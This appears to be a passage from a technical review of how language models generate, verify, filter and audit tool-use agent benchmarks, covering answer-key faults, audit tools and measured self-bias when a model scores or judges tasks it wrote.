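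The verifier could miss two of the faults in Mara's task. In the first, nobody has told Mara the date. If the pipeline hides half of the arguments and rounds up, it removes two of the three from `search_flights`, and the hint might read `search_flights(from=????, to=????, date=12 June)`. Because the hint reveals the date, the verifier can solve a task that is impossible for every agent without the hint. Hiding all the arguments would prevent this leak. In the second, F31 and F32 cost the same. The verifier passes the task whenever it books F31, because it checks whether the key can be reached, not whether the key is the only good answer.

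Gemini-3-Flash both writes the basic tasks and verifies them, which adds another risk. It may interpret an ambiguous request as originally intended, while another model interprets it differently and fails. Such an error would also bias the comparison towards Gemini-3-Flash.

The finished benchmark provides stronger evidence. In 263 of its 278 tasks, an agent without hints reached the target state with at least one simulated user, so very few tasks can be impossible. Keren and colleagues examined the other 15 by hand and found that all were valid and that the agents had made mistakes. The keys may still reject other good answers, since one success on a task doesn't rule out unfair failures on it.

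### Storing every solution

*When Tools Fail* lists multiple solutions because its benchmark, ToolMaze, tests whether agents find another way when a tool breaks. A model assembles a task graph from 270 tools. A program then checks that the graph has no loops and has the intended shape, and a second model checks that each tool's output makes sense as the next tool's input. The pipeline groups tools, or short sequences of tools, that can replace each other, and lists every order and combination that the graph allows. It removes redundant loops and needlessly long routes, and uses the shortest remaining route as the default.

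On the airline desk, a booking that requires a customer lookup and a flight search has two valid solutions, because either step can come first. If the airline added a second search tool that returned the same information, there would be four. ToolMaze has 100 tasks at each of four difficulty levels. Tasks at the simplest level have one solution each, those at the next two levels have an average of two, and those at the hardest have an average of six.

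The paper describes the list as provably complete. The proof applies to the graph and the declared substitutes, so the list can miss a solution if the graph lacks an arrow or if two interchangeable tools were not declared as substitutes. The list also consists of tool sequences, which don't distinguish booking F31 from booking F32.

A separate model rebuilds the dependencies from the request, and the pipeline keeps the task only if they match the original graph. This tests whether the request's wording calls for the stored solution, which replaying the calls cannot test. If the airline desk's path were book, cancel and refund, but the request only asked for a refund on an existing ticket, the second model would leave out the booking and the pipeline would reject the task.

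However, the three faulty versions of Mara's task would probably pass ToolMaze's reconstruction. The rebuilt graph is a search followed by a booking whether she wants to land before noon, never learned the date or could take either of two equally cheap flights. The errors are in the arguments and the database, and the second model reconstructs only the dependencies. The reconstruction tests whether a reader would choose the same tools without help, so it complements TASTE's verifier, which tests whether an agent can reach the target state with some help.

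### Checking the calls before the request exists

In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) take the solution-first order further than most. Their pipeline, which mainly produces training data, starts with abstract templates such as "find the entity, retrieve its data, analyse the data". A search fills each template with compatible tools, such as `match_company`, `retrieve_financial_statement` and `calculate_growth`. The pipeline then picks the arguments, runs the calls and has a model check the recorded run, called a trace. A model writes the request only after this check.

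The pipeline produced 2,587 valid traces (80.8%) and 616 invalid ones from 676 templates. The rate is high partly because the search had already discarded incompatible combinations of tools, and because the pipeline can pick new arguments or loosen its name matching when a call fails. This is good evidence that the method produces calls that run and fit together.

The check covers the order of the calls, their arguments, the dates and the overall coherence of the trace. It runs before the request is written, so it can't compare the trace with the request, and the 80.8% is therefore not the share of correct tasks. The same model generates the templates, checks the traces and then writes the requests.

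Each valid trace becomes three requests, 7,761 in total. The basic version states the goal and the entities involved, the intermediate version leaves out some details, and the challenging version may be a high-level or under-specified objective. All three share the same trace and results. If the trace calculates a company's revenue growth for one year, the challenging version might ask how the company has been doing. An agent could answer that by reporting profits or looking at five years, but its figures would not match the stored ones.

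The results on 200 test tasks are consistent with this problem but don't prove it. The model that completed the most answers did so for 86.0% of the tasks, but it matched only 8.25% of the numbers in the reference answers. It was a small model with nine billion parameters, so many of its answers may have been wrong. The scoring also compares numbers in order of appearance, so an answer with the right figures in a different order loses credit. Ouajdi and colleagues could find out how much the vague requests contributed by reporting the matches separately for the three versions, which share the same traces.

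### Comparing the parts of a task

Many of these faults are mismatches between parts that look fine on their own. In *AgentSuite* (2026), Suh, Ji and colleagues use this idea to build an audit method called COBA (component-based benchmark auditing). COBA divides a task into the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules, then checks for conflicts between them using fixed rules and a review by language models. On Mara's task, it would compare "lands before noon" in the request with F31's arrival time in the database.

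Suh and colleagues report that COBA closely matches expert reviewers on widely used agent benchmarks and finds problems that are hard to catch by hand. They also report that flawed tasks can change the outcome of an evaluation. Agreement with experts is useful but is a limited standard, because experts overlook faults too.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what experts overlook. Its tool, BenchGuard, gives a model the instruction, reference program, evaluation script and environment together. The tool found 12 defects, confirmed by the benchmark's creators, in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. In one, the instruction names one data file but the reference program reads another. In a second, the instruction specifies a chemical notation for molecules, but the evaluation script searches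 for drug names.

Experts had revised 17 of 50 bioinformatics tasks from the benchmark BIXBench, correcting 24 separate problems. Five models between them identified 20 of the 24 exactly, and the best single model identified 13. The models also found a problem the experts had missed. One reference program removes two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the instruction doesn't mention this, so an agent that analyses all the data as instructed can get a different answer.

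Tu and colleagues attribute such omissions to solution fixation, in which people who know a solution stop noticing the choices it contains. They point out that reference programs usually come from existing code, so the instruction has to be written after the solution. Solution-first generation follows the same order, and a generator model with the gold solution in its prompt could easily make the same mistake.

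Auditing the 50 tasks with all five models cost less than $15. The models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or matters of opinion, and people spent less than an hour sorting through those that didn't match a known problem. The method is therefore a practical way to find candidates for human review, but letting the models delete or rewrite tasks unsupervised would be much riskier.

### Faults in tasks that people wrote

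A high rate of faults in generated tasks would count against generating them only if people made fewer mistakes when writing tasks by hand. The audits don't settle whether people do, because they either cover mostly hand-written tasks or don't record whether a person or a model wrote them.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the tasks | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | People | Doing nothing passes 38% |
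| τ²-bench, airline | People | 8 of 50 needed a substantial correction |
| τ²-bench, retail | People | 9 of 86 needed a substantial correction, and experts rejected 11 of 112 verdicts |
| LiveMCPBench | People wrote the reference steps; the audit doesn't say who wrote the requests | Experts rejected 29 of 95 verdicts |
| BFCL v4 and MCP-Atlas | The audit doesn't say | Experts rejected 52 of 289 verdicts |

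LiveMCPBench has human reference steps, but its scoring normally ignores them and uses key points that a model writes for each run. Its errors are therefore evidence about model-written scoring criteria more than about tasks, and the 18.5% from the 2026 audit is not an error rate for model-written tasks.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) give a broader base rate in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for problems serious enough to make a task unsolvable, including wrong answers, ambiguous instructions and missing software. It flagged 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of the 3,337 tasks that involve agents or tool use. Language models generated only some of these tasks, and the researchers attribute many of the faults to experts who leave out things they take for granted.

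Some of the flags are wrong. In a test of the method with Claude Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks with known problems, between 41% and 58% of its findings exactly matched a known problem. Some of the other findings were real problems that nobody had listed. The method also missed between 17% and 38% of the known problems. The true rate for agent benchmarks could therefore be well below or somewhat above 20.6%, but it is unlikely to be close to zero.

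Human reviewers found a fault in 12% of TaskBench tasks, which is the most comparable figure for generated tasks. It falls between the 10% and 16% of hand-made τ²-bench tasks that needed substantial corrections. The similarity means little, because TaskBench's requests don't depend on a database and its reviewers looked for different faults. A fair comparison would need generated and hand-made tasks for the same tools, and reviewers who don't know which are which.

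## Whether a model scores higher on tasks it wrote

A benchmark can favour the model that wrote it even when the answer key is correct. That model may find its own wording easier to follow, or it may have picked situations it handles well. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this advantage and calls it self-bias.

A high raw score isn't enough to show self-bias, because the tasks may simply be easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same benchmark. They do this once for the benchmark the model wrote and once for a benchmark that people wrote, then subtract:

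B(M) = S_own(M) / S̄_own − S_human(M) / S̄_human

Here S(M) is the score of model M, and S̄ is the reference models' average. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 0.64. On the human benchmark, it scores 0.66 and they average 0.60. Its relative scores are 1.25 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.15. The model is better than average, but its own benchmark makes it look 25% better instead of 10%.

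A model can do badly on its own tasks and still have a positive self-bias. Gemini-3-Flash scored far lower on the TASTE tasks it wrote than on τ²-bench, but the drop alone doesn't rule out self-bias, because the other models' scores may have fallen further.

### Measurements in question answering

Yuan and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote one benchmark in mathematics and one in language understanding, answered the questions written by all seven, and served as a reference for the others. The human benchmarks were MATH and MMLU-Pro. None of the questions involve tools, so the results apply to question answering rather than agents.

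The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some of the individual figures are unreliable, because a statistical test suggested that two models had seen material from MATH and four had seen material from MMLU-Pro. Such exposure raises a model's score on the human benchmark and so hides some of its self-bias.

The averages don't have this problem. Each model's score is measured relative to the mean of all seven, so the relative scores on any one benchmark always average 1, whichever models had seen the questions. An average self-bias of 0.103 therefore means a model's score on its own mathematics benchmark was, on average, 10.3% above the group's mean.

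To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time.

| Possible cause | How they measured it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The model writes the answer key for human questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Topic | The model writes the questions; another model rewords and answers them | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | The model rewords human questions and keeps the human answers | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

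Each percentage is one effect's share of the sum of all three. The sums (0.137 and 0.068) are larger than the self-bias they are meant to explain, so the effects probably overlap. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators in the topic measurement, and any mistakes it made would affect that row. Even so, wrong labels lead by so much in both subjects that they are probably still the largest effect.

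### How a wrong answer key helps its author

Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and one of them writes the answer key, which contains 20 errors. When that model later takes the test, it repeats 15 of those errors, which count as correct. Its answers also match the key on 76 of the other 85 questions, so it scores 91.

The rival model makes its mistakes on different questions. Of the 80 questions with a correct key, it gets about 64 right. On the 20 with a wrong key, its right answers are marked wrong, and it gains perhaps one point by making the same mistake as the author model. It scores about 65 in total, whereas both models would have scored 80 if the whole key had been correct.

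Yuan and colleagues also prove that this advantage exists on average. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to a question, and assume that the model draws its label and its later answer independently from these probabilities. They compare how often models match their own labels with how often they match those of a model picked at random from the group of T models. The difference is

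(1 / 2T²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²,

which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative.

For example, model A answers "12" 80% of the time and "15" otherwise, while model B answers "12" 40% of the time and "15" otherwise. A matches labels it wrote 68% of the time and B does so 52% of the time, an average of 60%. If each model is equally likely to have written the label, the average falls to 52%. This calculation doesn't use the right answer, so models gain from being consistent even when they are wrong.

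The proof covers the average, so individual models can be exceptions. A model that answers "12" 60% of the time would match its own label 52% of the time, but it would match 60% of the time if the key were always "12".

### Writing the test and judging it

Many tasks have no single right answer, so a model also has to judge the results. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies models as both task writers and judges in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every language direction. All three models translated the texts, and the model that wrote each text rated its translations from 1 to 6.

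Xu and colleagues turn the ratings into ranks from 1 (best) to 3. They define self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the other two models. Because the baseline is the other models' rankings instead of a human benchmark, the size of the bias isn't comparable with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

Each model had the best average rank on the benchmark it wrote for translation from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English. On GPT-4.1's benchmark, GPT-4.1 averaged 1.22, ahead of Gemini (1.51) and Claude (1.78). On Claude's benchmark, Claude came first with 1.12 and GPT-4.1 came last with 1.51.

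To separate the two roles, Xu and colleagues scored the translations of the generated texts with MetricX-QE, an independent program. They also had the models judge translations of human-written texts. The table reverses the sign of the original figures, so a positive number means that a model favours itself.

| What the model does | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
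| Judges translations of human texts only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Writes and judges | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

For all three models, the bias was larger when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the combined bias isn't simply the sum of the two. Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves slightly more when they only judged, using human texts, than when they did both. The human texts differ from the generated ones, so the middle row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

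Part of the writing bias comes from a lack of variety. In Aymara and Bemba, each model's texts resembled one another more than the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrase over and over. Gemini was better than the other models at leaving this repetition out of its translations, which helped it on its own test.

Xu and colleagues then compared the 50 most repetitive texts from each model with the 50 most varied, again using the independent program. With the varied texts, the bias fell from 0.24 to 0.17 for Gemini, from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.21 to slightly below zero for Claude. When the models also acted as judges, variety made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

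Bias was also much smaller when the models wrote in English, never more than 0.15 in either direction. This is relevant to agent benchmarks, which are mostly in English. But in a separate test with chatbot questions in English, GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by 0.21, while the other two models' bias was close to zero.

### What should carry over to agents

Agent benchmarks that run their gold solutions should have less of the wrong-label bias. A model might give 418 as the answer to 17 × 24, but a call to `book_flight` won't return a booking for a flight that doesn't exist. If running the solutions removed the wrong-label bias completely, the effects of topic and style would remain. Yuan and colleagues measured these at a combined 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. On a benchmark with an average success rate of 60%, that would be an advantage of about 2.7 or 0.8 percentage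 points.

This is inferred from question answering, so the figure for agents could be higher or lower. Topic bias might be smaller, because a program samples the tools and the generator model only invents a situation around them. But agent benchmarks contain more text that a model may have written, including tool descriptions, company policies and the simulated user's messages.

Running the solution also doesn't determine what an ambiguous request means. If a task asks for the "best" flight to Rome and the answer key lists the cheapest one, the model that wrote the task may read "best" as cheapest again when it is tested, which would raise its score.

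Using a model to judge the outcome also reintroduces the judging bias, and its size is hard to predict. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated judges' self-bias on text tasks and found little or none for most GPT, Claude and Mistral models, with exceptions that depended on what the judge was rating. Most models favoured themselves more when judging open-ended answers than when judging summaries.

### GPT-4's scores on TaskBench

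TaskBench is an early case of testing a model on tasks it wrote. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the tasks and their reference steps, then tested it alongside other models.

One part of the scoring depends on GPT-4's wording. To grade how a model breaks a request into steps, Shen and colleagues use ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences two texts share. If the reference step is "Find the cheapest flight", a model that writes "Look up the lowest fare" gets credit only for "the". GPT-4 scored about 10% higher than the other models on the single-word and word-pair measures. A model that tends to phrase steps as GPT-4 does would have an advantage even if its plan were no better.

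GPT-4 also led on measures that depend less on wording. Shen and colleagues report 48 comparisons of how well models choose tools, connect them and fill in their arguments, and GPT-4 came first in 47. The exception was choosing Hugging Face tools for branching tasks, where Claude 2 scored 84.5 and GPT-4 scored 82.9.

This result is consistent with self-bias, but also with GPT-4 simply being the best model. GPT-4 wrote the requests from lists of tools, so it may have been unusually good at working back from those requests to the tools. But it led by 16 points in connecting multimedia tools, which wording alone could not have produced. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no obvious advantage from being related to GPT-4, and scored below both Claude 2 and Gemini Pro in choosing tools from all three sets.

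On TaskBench, GPT-4 scored 81.5 in choosing Hugging Face tools, and the ten models in the main comparison averaged 63.8, so GPT-4's relative score was 1.28. Its self-bias would be zero if its relative score were also 1.28 on requests that people wrote for the same tools, and 0.18 if that score were 1.10. TaskBench has no such human-written requests, so its results can't distinguish between these two cases.

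MCP-Bench leaves a similar doubt, because its top scorer, GPT-5, comes from the same company as o4-mini, its generator and default judge.

### Comparing tasks from different model families

Some agent benchmarks use several generator models, which allows a more direct comparison. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal et al., 2025) tests whether an agent can find a problem hidden among dozens of emails, calendar entries and documents, and choose the action that solves it. Three models each generated 53 tasks, and GPT-5 attempted all of them.

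| Who wrote the tasks | GPT-5's score for finding the relevant documents (F1) | Tasks GPT-5 solved completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

Pasternak and colleagues conclude that a single generator can leave patterns in the data that help models from the same family. The large gap in finding documents fits that explanation, but GPT-5 was the only model they ran, and the documents in Claude's tasks may just be harder to find. Running Claude Sonnet 4 on the same 159 tasks would have helped to separate the two explanations. The evidence from complete solutions is weaker still, because GPT-5 solved about 16 of the tasks from its closest relative, GPT-5-mini, and 14 of those from Claude.

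*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) compares many more models, testing 24 on 750 tasks. To create the tasks, an agent first pursues a goal on live servers. A model from a different family then turns each successful run into a task with a list of required effects. A program checks whether later agents produce those effects, and a task counts as solved only if an agent succeeds in all three attempts.

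For 17 of the models, a model from the same family wrote some of the tasks. On average, these 17 scored 0.5 percentage points higher on their own family's tasks than on the rest, and Kamiński and colleagues conclude that there is no systematic self-preference. But the difference varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.2 points higher on its own family's tasks and GLM-5.1 scored 25.5 points higher, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19.0 points lower and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18.5 points lower.

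These differences reflect task difficulty as well as any self-bias. If the Claude models wrote unusually hard tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 would do worse on those tasks than on the rest, even if it had an advantage over its competitors on them. The average is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias. Six of the 17 models belong to the Qwen family and three to Google's Gemma family. Giving each of the ten families equal weight raises the average to 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to +13, which is consistent with a self-bias of five points or with none.

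Differences in difficulty can also make a model appear to have an advantage on its own work when models judge agents. In *PADMÉ* (2026), gpt-oss-120b was 9.1 percentage points more accurate at judging its own runs than those of other agents. But the average accuracy of 25 judges was also highest on gpt-oss-120b's runs, at 74.9%, compared with 70.5% and 65.1% for the other two agents. Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from its runs being easier to judge in general.

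Kamiński and colleagues also recalculated the ranking without each model's own-family tasks. It barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.997, although GLM-5.1 fell from second to third. This is good evidence that authorship had little effect on the overall order, but it doesn't show that self-bias was small, because each family wrote only a minority of the tasks. For example, GLM-5.1's 25.5-point difference raised its overall score by only 3.9 points.

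### The experiment that would isolate self-bias

To separate self-bias from difficulty and from real ability, every agent has to attempt every generator's tasks. Here is an invented example with two models, with success rates in percent:

| | Tasks by A | Tasks by B | Tasks by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Agent B | 55 | 45 | 50 |

A leads B by 10 points on the human-written tasks, by 15 on the tasks A wrote and by 5 on the tasks B wrote. Each model therefore gains 5 points relative to the other on tasks it wrote. B's tasks are harder than A's, so B scores 10 points lower on its own tasks than on A's, and comparing only those two scores would have given the opposite impression.

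In a full version of this experiment, the developer would give several generator models the same tools and the same sampled paths, so that the tasks differ only in what the models wrote. People would also write tasks for those paths. The agents tested would include all the generator models and a few models from families that wrote none of the tasks.

The simulated user would have to be the same model for every agent, and not one of the models being tested. Otherwise an agent might do well because it is talking to a copy of itself. The effect of the simulated user could easily hide a small self-bias, since Jain and Sandhu found that changing the simulated user moved one agent's average score by up to 15 points. Repeating the experiment with a second simulated user would show whether the result depends on that choice. A program would check the final state, so no judge could favour its own work.

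No agent study seems to have run this full experiment. *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Eight models each wrote six cybersecurity tasks that require an agent to break into a system and find a hidden code, and every model attempted all 48. The study had no simulated users to complicate the results, but it also had no human-written tasks as a control. It used the results to find out which models wrote the hardest tasks, rather than to estimate self-bias.

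The three OpenAI models wrote the hardest tasks. With each model's attempts at its own tasks excluded, average scores on these tasks were between 3.23 and 4.20 out of 10, compared with at least 6.37 on tasks written by the other models. Including those attempts didn't change the order of difficulty, but this doesn't rule out self-bias, because each average also includes seven other models' scores. A model's advantage on its own tasks would have to be very large to change the order.

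The published averages allow a rough estimate for one model, GPT-5.6-Terra. The scores on the other tasks follow from its overall average.

| | 18 tasks by OpenAI models | 30 tasks by other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra's score | 5.87 | 8.86 |
| Average of all eight models | 4.07 | 6.94 |
| Relative score | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Lead in points | 1.80 | 1.92 |

When other models' tasks replace the human-written ones, the formula gives GPT-5.6-Terra a family advantage of about 0.17. In points, however, its lead is slightly smaller on its own family's tasks. The two results differ because the same lead in points is a larger ratio when all models score low. GPT-5.6-Terra also scores close to the maximum on the easier tasks, which limits its possible lead. A crossed experiment should therefore use generators whose tasks are about equally difficult, or report both measures.

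The experiment also needs many more tasks. These estimates assume that agents succeed about half the time and that their successes on the same task have a correlation of 0.3. With eight generators that also serve as the agents, about 80 tasks per generator would give an 80% chance of detecting an average self-bias of five points. With six tasks per generator, the bias would have to be about 18 points for the same chance of detection. Measuring a five-point bias for one particular model against the human control would take around 1,250 tasks of each kind. A feasible experiment could therefore settle whether agents have a self-bias in general, but correcting the score of any one model would take many more tasks.

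### Remedies and how well they work

Developers can reduce self-bias without knowing exactly how large it is. Yuan and colleagues combine several remedies, all of which use more than one generator model:

- **Shared topics:** the generators pool their lists of topics and other attributes before they write questions.
- **Cross-paraphrasing:** a randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- **Label correction:** the author sees the other models' answers and reconsiders its own.
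- **Pooling:** the final benchmark takes questions from all the generators.

They also weight the pool, starting with an equal share for each generator's benchmark. An algorithm then calculates how closely each benchmark's scores correlate with the whole pool's, gives larger shares to the benchmarks that agree more, and repeats this until the shares settle.

The table shows the average self-bias after each step. The starting values are higher than the 0.103 and 0.058 reported above because these tests used random selections of models from a larger group of 16.

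| Remedies | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross-paraphrasing only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Label correction only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, with equal pooling | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, with weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

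Pooling accounts for most of the reduction in bias. In mathematics, the three changes to individual questions removed only about a sixth of the bias. Wrong labels were the main cause, but label correction had a modest effect, probably because it corrected few of them. By o3-mini's assessment, all the question-level changes together raised the share of correct labels only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Pooling reduces self-bias largely because each model has an advantage only on the questions it wrote, which make up a third of the test when three models contribute equally. With equal shares, the self-bias was 0.031 for three generators and 0.008 for seven. Weighting helped more when there were more generators, since the algorithm must compare several benchmarks to identify one that deviates from the rest. It could fail if most of the generators came from one family, because their shared bias would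 look like agreement. The whole procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

If three models each write a third of a benchmark's questions and each has a nine-point advantage on its own questions, each gains three points on the whole benchmark, while a model that wrote none gains nothing. This difference could matter when a developer adds new models to an old leaderboard.

Nobody has measured how well these remedies work on agent tasks. Pooling should transfer easily, and DynamicMCPBench already uses it. Cross-paraphrasing is riskier because a model that rewords Mara's request might drop the date or change "cheapest" to "cheap", so the developer would have to recheck the reworded request against the key.

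A company choosing between a few agents can take a simpler precaution and generate the tasks with a model from a family that isn't among the candidates, though that model may still be biased. When Xu and colleagues had their three models benchmark smaller open models, the rankings mostly agreed, but GPT-4.1 showed a specific bias towards Qwen3-32B, a model from a different company.

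## How models decide which tasks survive

After a model generates a task, further model calls determine whether it stays in the benchmark. This filtering can change which agent scores highest, even if every remaining task is sound.

Filtering tasks by a model's results favours that model if the developer keeps the tasks it solved, and disadvantages it if the developer keeps the ones it failed. Suppose agents A and B each solve half of 100 tasks on average. A has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 10% chance on each of the rest, while B has a 50% chance on every task. If the developer has A attempt each task once and keeps the ones it solves, about 50 tasks remain, and about 45 of them are tasks A has a 90% chance of solving. On the finished test, A scores about 82% and B scores about 50%. If the developer keeps the tasks A failed instead, A scores about 18% and B still scores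 about 50%.

### Judging a task without attempting it

The filter that needs the least compute is a language model that reads all or part of a task and judges whether it makes sense. In TASTE, Gemini-3-Flash does this for tool sequences. Keren and colleagues instruct it to reject a sequence that calls the same tool three times in a row or continues after the agent has transferred the customer to a person.

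The instructions are inconsistent about whether a record can be changed without looking it up first. One rule waives the lookup if the sequence doesn't identify the customer, but an example marks a lone `cancel_reservation` as invalid because no lookup precedes it. A judge that follows the example would reject many one-call solutions, including one like Mei Davis's return in τ-bench. The surviving tasks would then be longer and contain more lookups than the tasks people write.

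Gemini-3-Flash writes each task and then, under a separate prompt, checks the request, the database and the solution against the policy. It may reject the task only if no competent agent could complete it, for example because the solution cancels an order that the database lists as delivered. This rule keeps the model from rejecting tasks just because they are difficult, but it also lets ambiguous tasks through.

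### Requiring a solver to succeed

If a task is kept only when a model solves it without help, the benchmark can't contain tasks that the model never solves. Tasks that it solves only occasionally become rare too. If the model gets two attempts at each task, one that it solves 80% of the time has a 96% chance of being kept, and one that it solves 10% of the time has a 19% chance. The resulting benchmark can show that an agent is weaker than the model used for filtering, but it can't easily show that an agent is much stronger.

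TASTE raises this ceiling by giving its verifier hints. In the reported runs, the hints left out 30% of each call's arguments (rounded up). Without hints, the verifier, Gemini-3-Flash, solved only 34% of the finished airline tasks when it also played the user.

There is probably still some ceiling on how difficult the tasks can be. The verifier rejected 17% to 25% of the valid hand-made tasks in its accuracy test, and if those were mostly the difficult ones, it also makes the benchmark easier. People could check whether this happens by attempting a sample of the rejected tasks.

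Checking a task in parts is another way past the ceiling. *TaskCraft* (Shi, Cao et al., 2026) starts with a question that takes one tool to answer, such as who directed *Interstellar*. It then replaces the film's title with a description, so the agent has to find the director of the science fiction film released on 7 November 2014. A model checks the added link and the new wording, but no agent has to solve the combined question. The pipeline can therefore produce tasks that are too hard for the agent that checked the original question.

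The agent Smolagents failed about half of the web and PDF tasks in a sample of 1,000, and 78% of the image tasks. Some of these failures may be due to flawed tasks. Human reviewers judged 82.3% of 48 extended tasks to be valid, and found that 83.3% of 60 single-tool tasks had only one answer. The film question, for example, has a second answer if another science fiction film came out that day.

### Keeping only tasks that need tools

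A question that a model can answer from memory doesn't test whether it can use tools. Shi and colleagues therefore give each single-tool question to an agent that has tools but can take only a few steps, and to a model without tools. They keep the question if a judge finds the stored answer in the agent's reply but not in the other model's.

This removes well-known facts, which the second model already knows, but also anything the agent can't find in a few steps. In the first version of the pipeline, 54.9% of the questions passed. Shi and colleagues then added examples to the generator's prompt and chose the prompt with the highest pass rate, which raised the share to 68.1%. This saves work but may make new questions more like those that passed before.

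Whether a question needs a tool also depends on the model and the date. A newer model may have learned the answer in training, so the developer has to repeat the check. The filter also biases comparisons, because it selects questions that one model solved and the other didn't. If both models later take the test, the first has an advantage like agent A's in the opening example, and the second has a disadvantage when it answers from memory.

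The filter would remove almost nothing from the airline desk tasks. Mara's flights exist only in an invented database, so no model could give F31's €140 price without looking it up. To catch tasks that don't need tools, a filter would have to check for other leaks, such as a request that already names the flight.

### Dropping tasks that models find easy

Some developers have a panel of models attempt every question, then remove the questions that too many of the models solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that if the same answers are used for filtering and scoring, a model can't score higher by being on the panel than it would if an outside model took its place.

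Suppose a panel has four models and the developer keeps a question if fewer than two solve it. Model A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. In that case, the developer drops the question if A solves it and keeps it if A fails. A's result can therefore remove only questions that A solved.

In Li's tests on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the penalty persisted when the panel members answered the questions in another prompt format. Models that hadn't voted also had a small penalty if half the panel came from their model family. The tests didn't involve agents with tools.

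Filtering against a single model can have larger effects. Phang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Evaluated models usually fell several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used the same pretrained model they were built on. Only the weakest models didn't fall, because they were already at the bottom.

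### Making TASTE's tasks harder

TASTE rewrites tasks to make them harder instead of selecting the ones that models fail. Gemini-3-Pro first chooses a way to mislead the agent about each call that changes the database. It then adds decoy records and rewrites the user's instructions, leaving the gold solution unchanged. In Mara's task, it might add a €120 flight with no free seats. Mara would insist on that flight and give someone else's customer number, but she would back down once the agent showed her the records.

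In the original version of one airline task, a customer called Liam Cohen gives his reservation numbers when asked and requests $50 for a delay. In the harder version, he withholds the numbers, tries to pay with a card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level than he has and demands $150.

The rewritten tasks test whether an agent checks what customers tell it, but they contain a far higher share of difficult customers than an airline is likely to meet. Gemini-3-Pro has to plan at least one trick for every call that changes the database. If a rewritten task repeatedly fails validation, the pipeline tries a milder rewrite, and if that fails too, it keeps the original task. The verifier's ability therefore also limits how hard the rewritten tasks can be.

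The table shows success rates on the corrected edition of τ²-bench's hand-made airline tasks and on TASTE's airline tasks. The drops are relative, so a drop from 72% to 34% counts as 52.8%.

| Agent | Gemini-3-Flash plays the user | Fall | GPT-5.2 plays the user | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 34% | 52.8% | 82% → 56% | 31.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58% → 21% | 63.8% | 66% → 36% | 45.5% |
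| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 14.0% | 58% → 34% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 11.1% | Not tested | |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 49% → 41% | 16.3% | 48% → 36% | 25.0% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% → 13% | 74.0% | 36% → 10% | 72.2% |

Whether the tasks seem to disadvantage Gemini, the model family that wrote them, can depend on which model simulates the user. With Gemini-3-Flash as the user, both Gemini agents lost more than half of their success rate, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost little. With GPT-5.2 as the user, GPT-5.2's success rate fell further than Gemini-3-Flash's.

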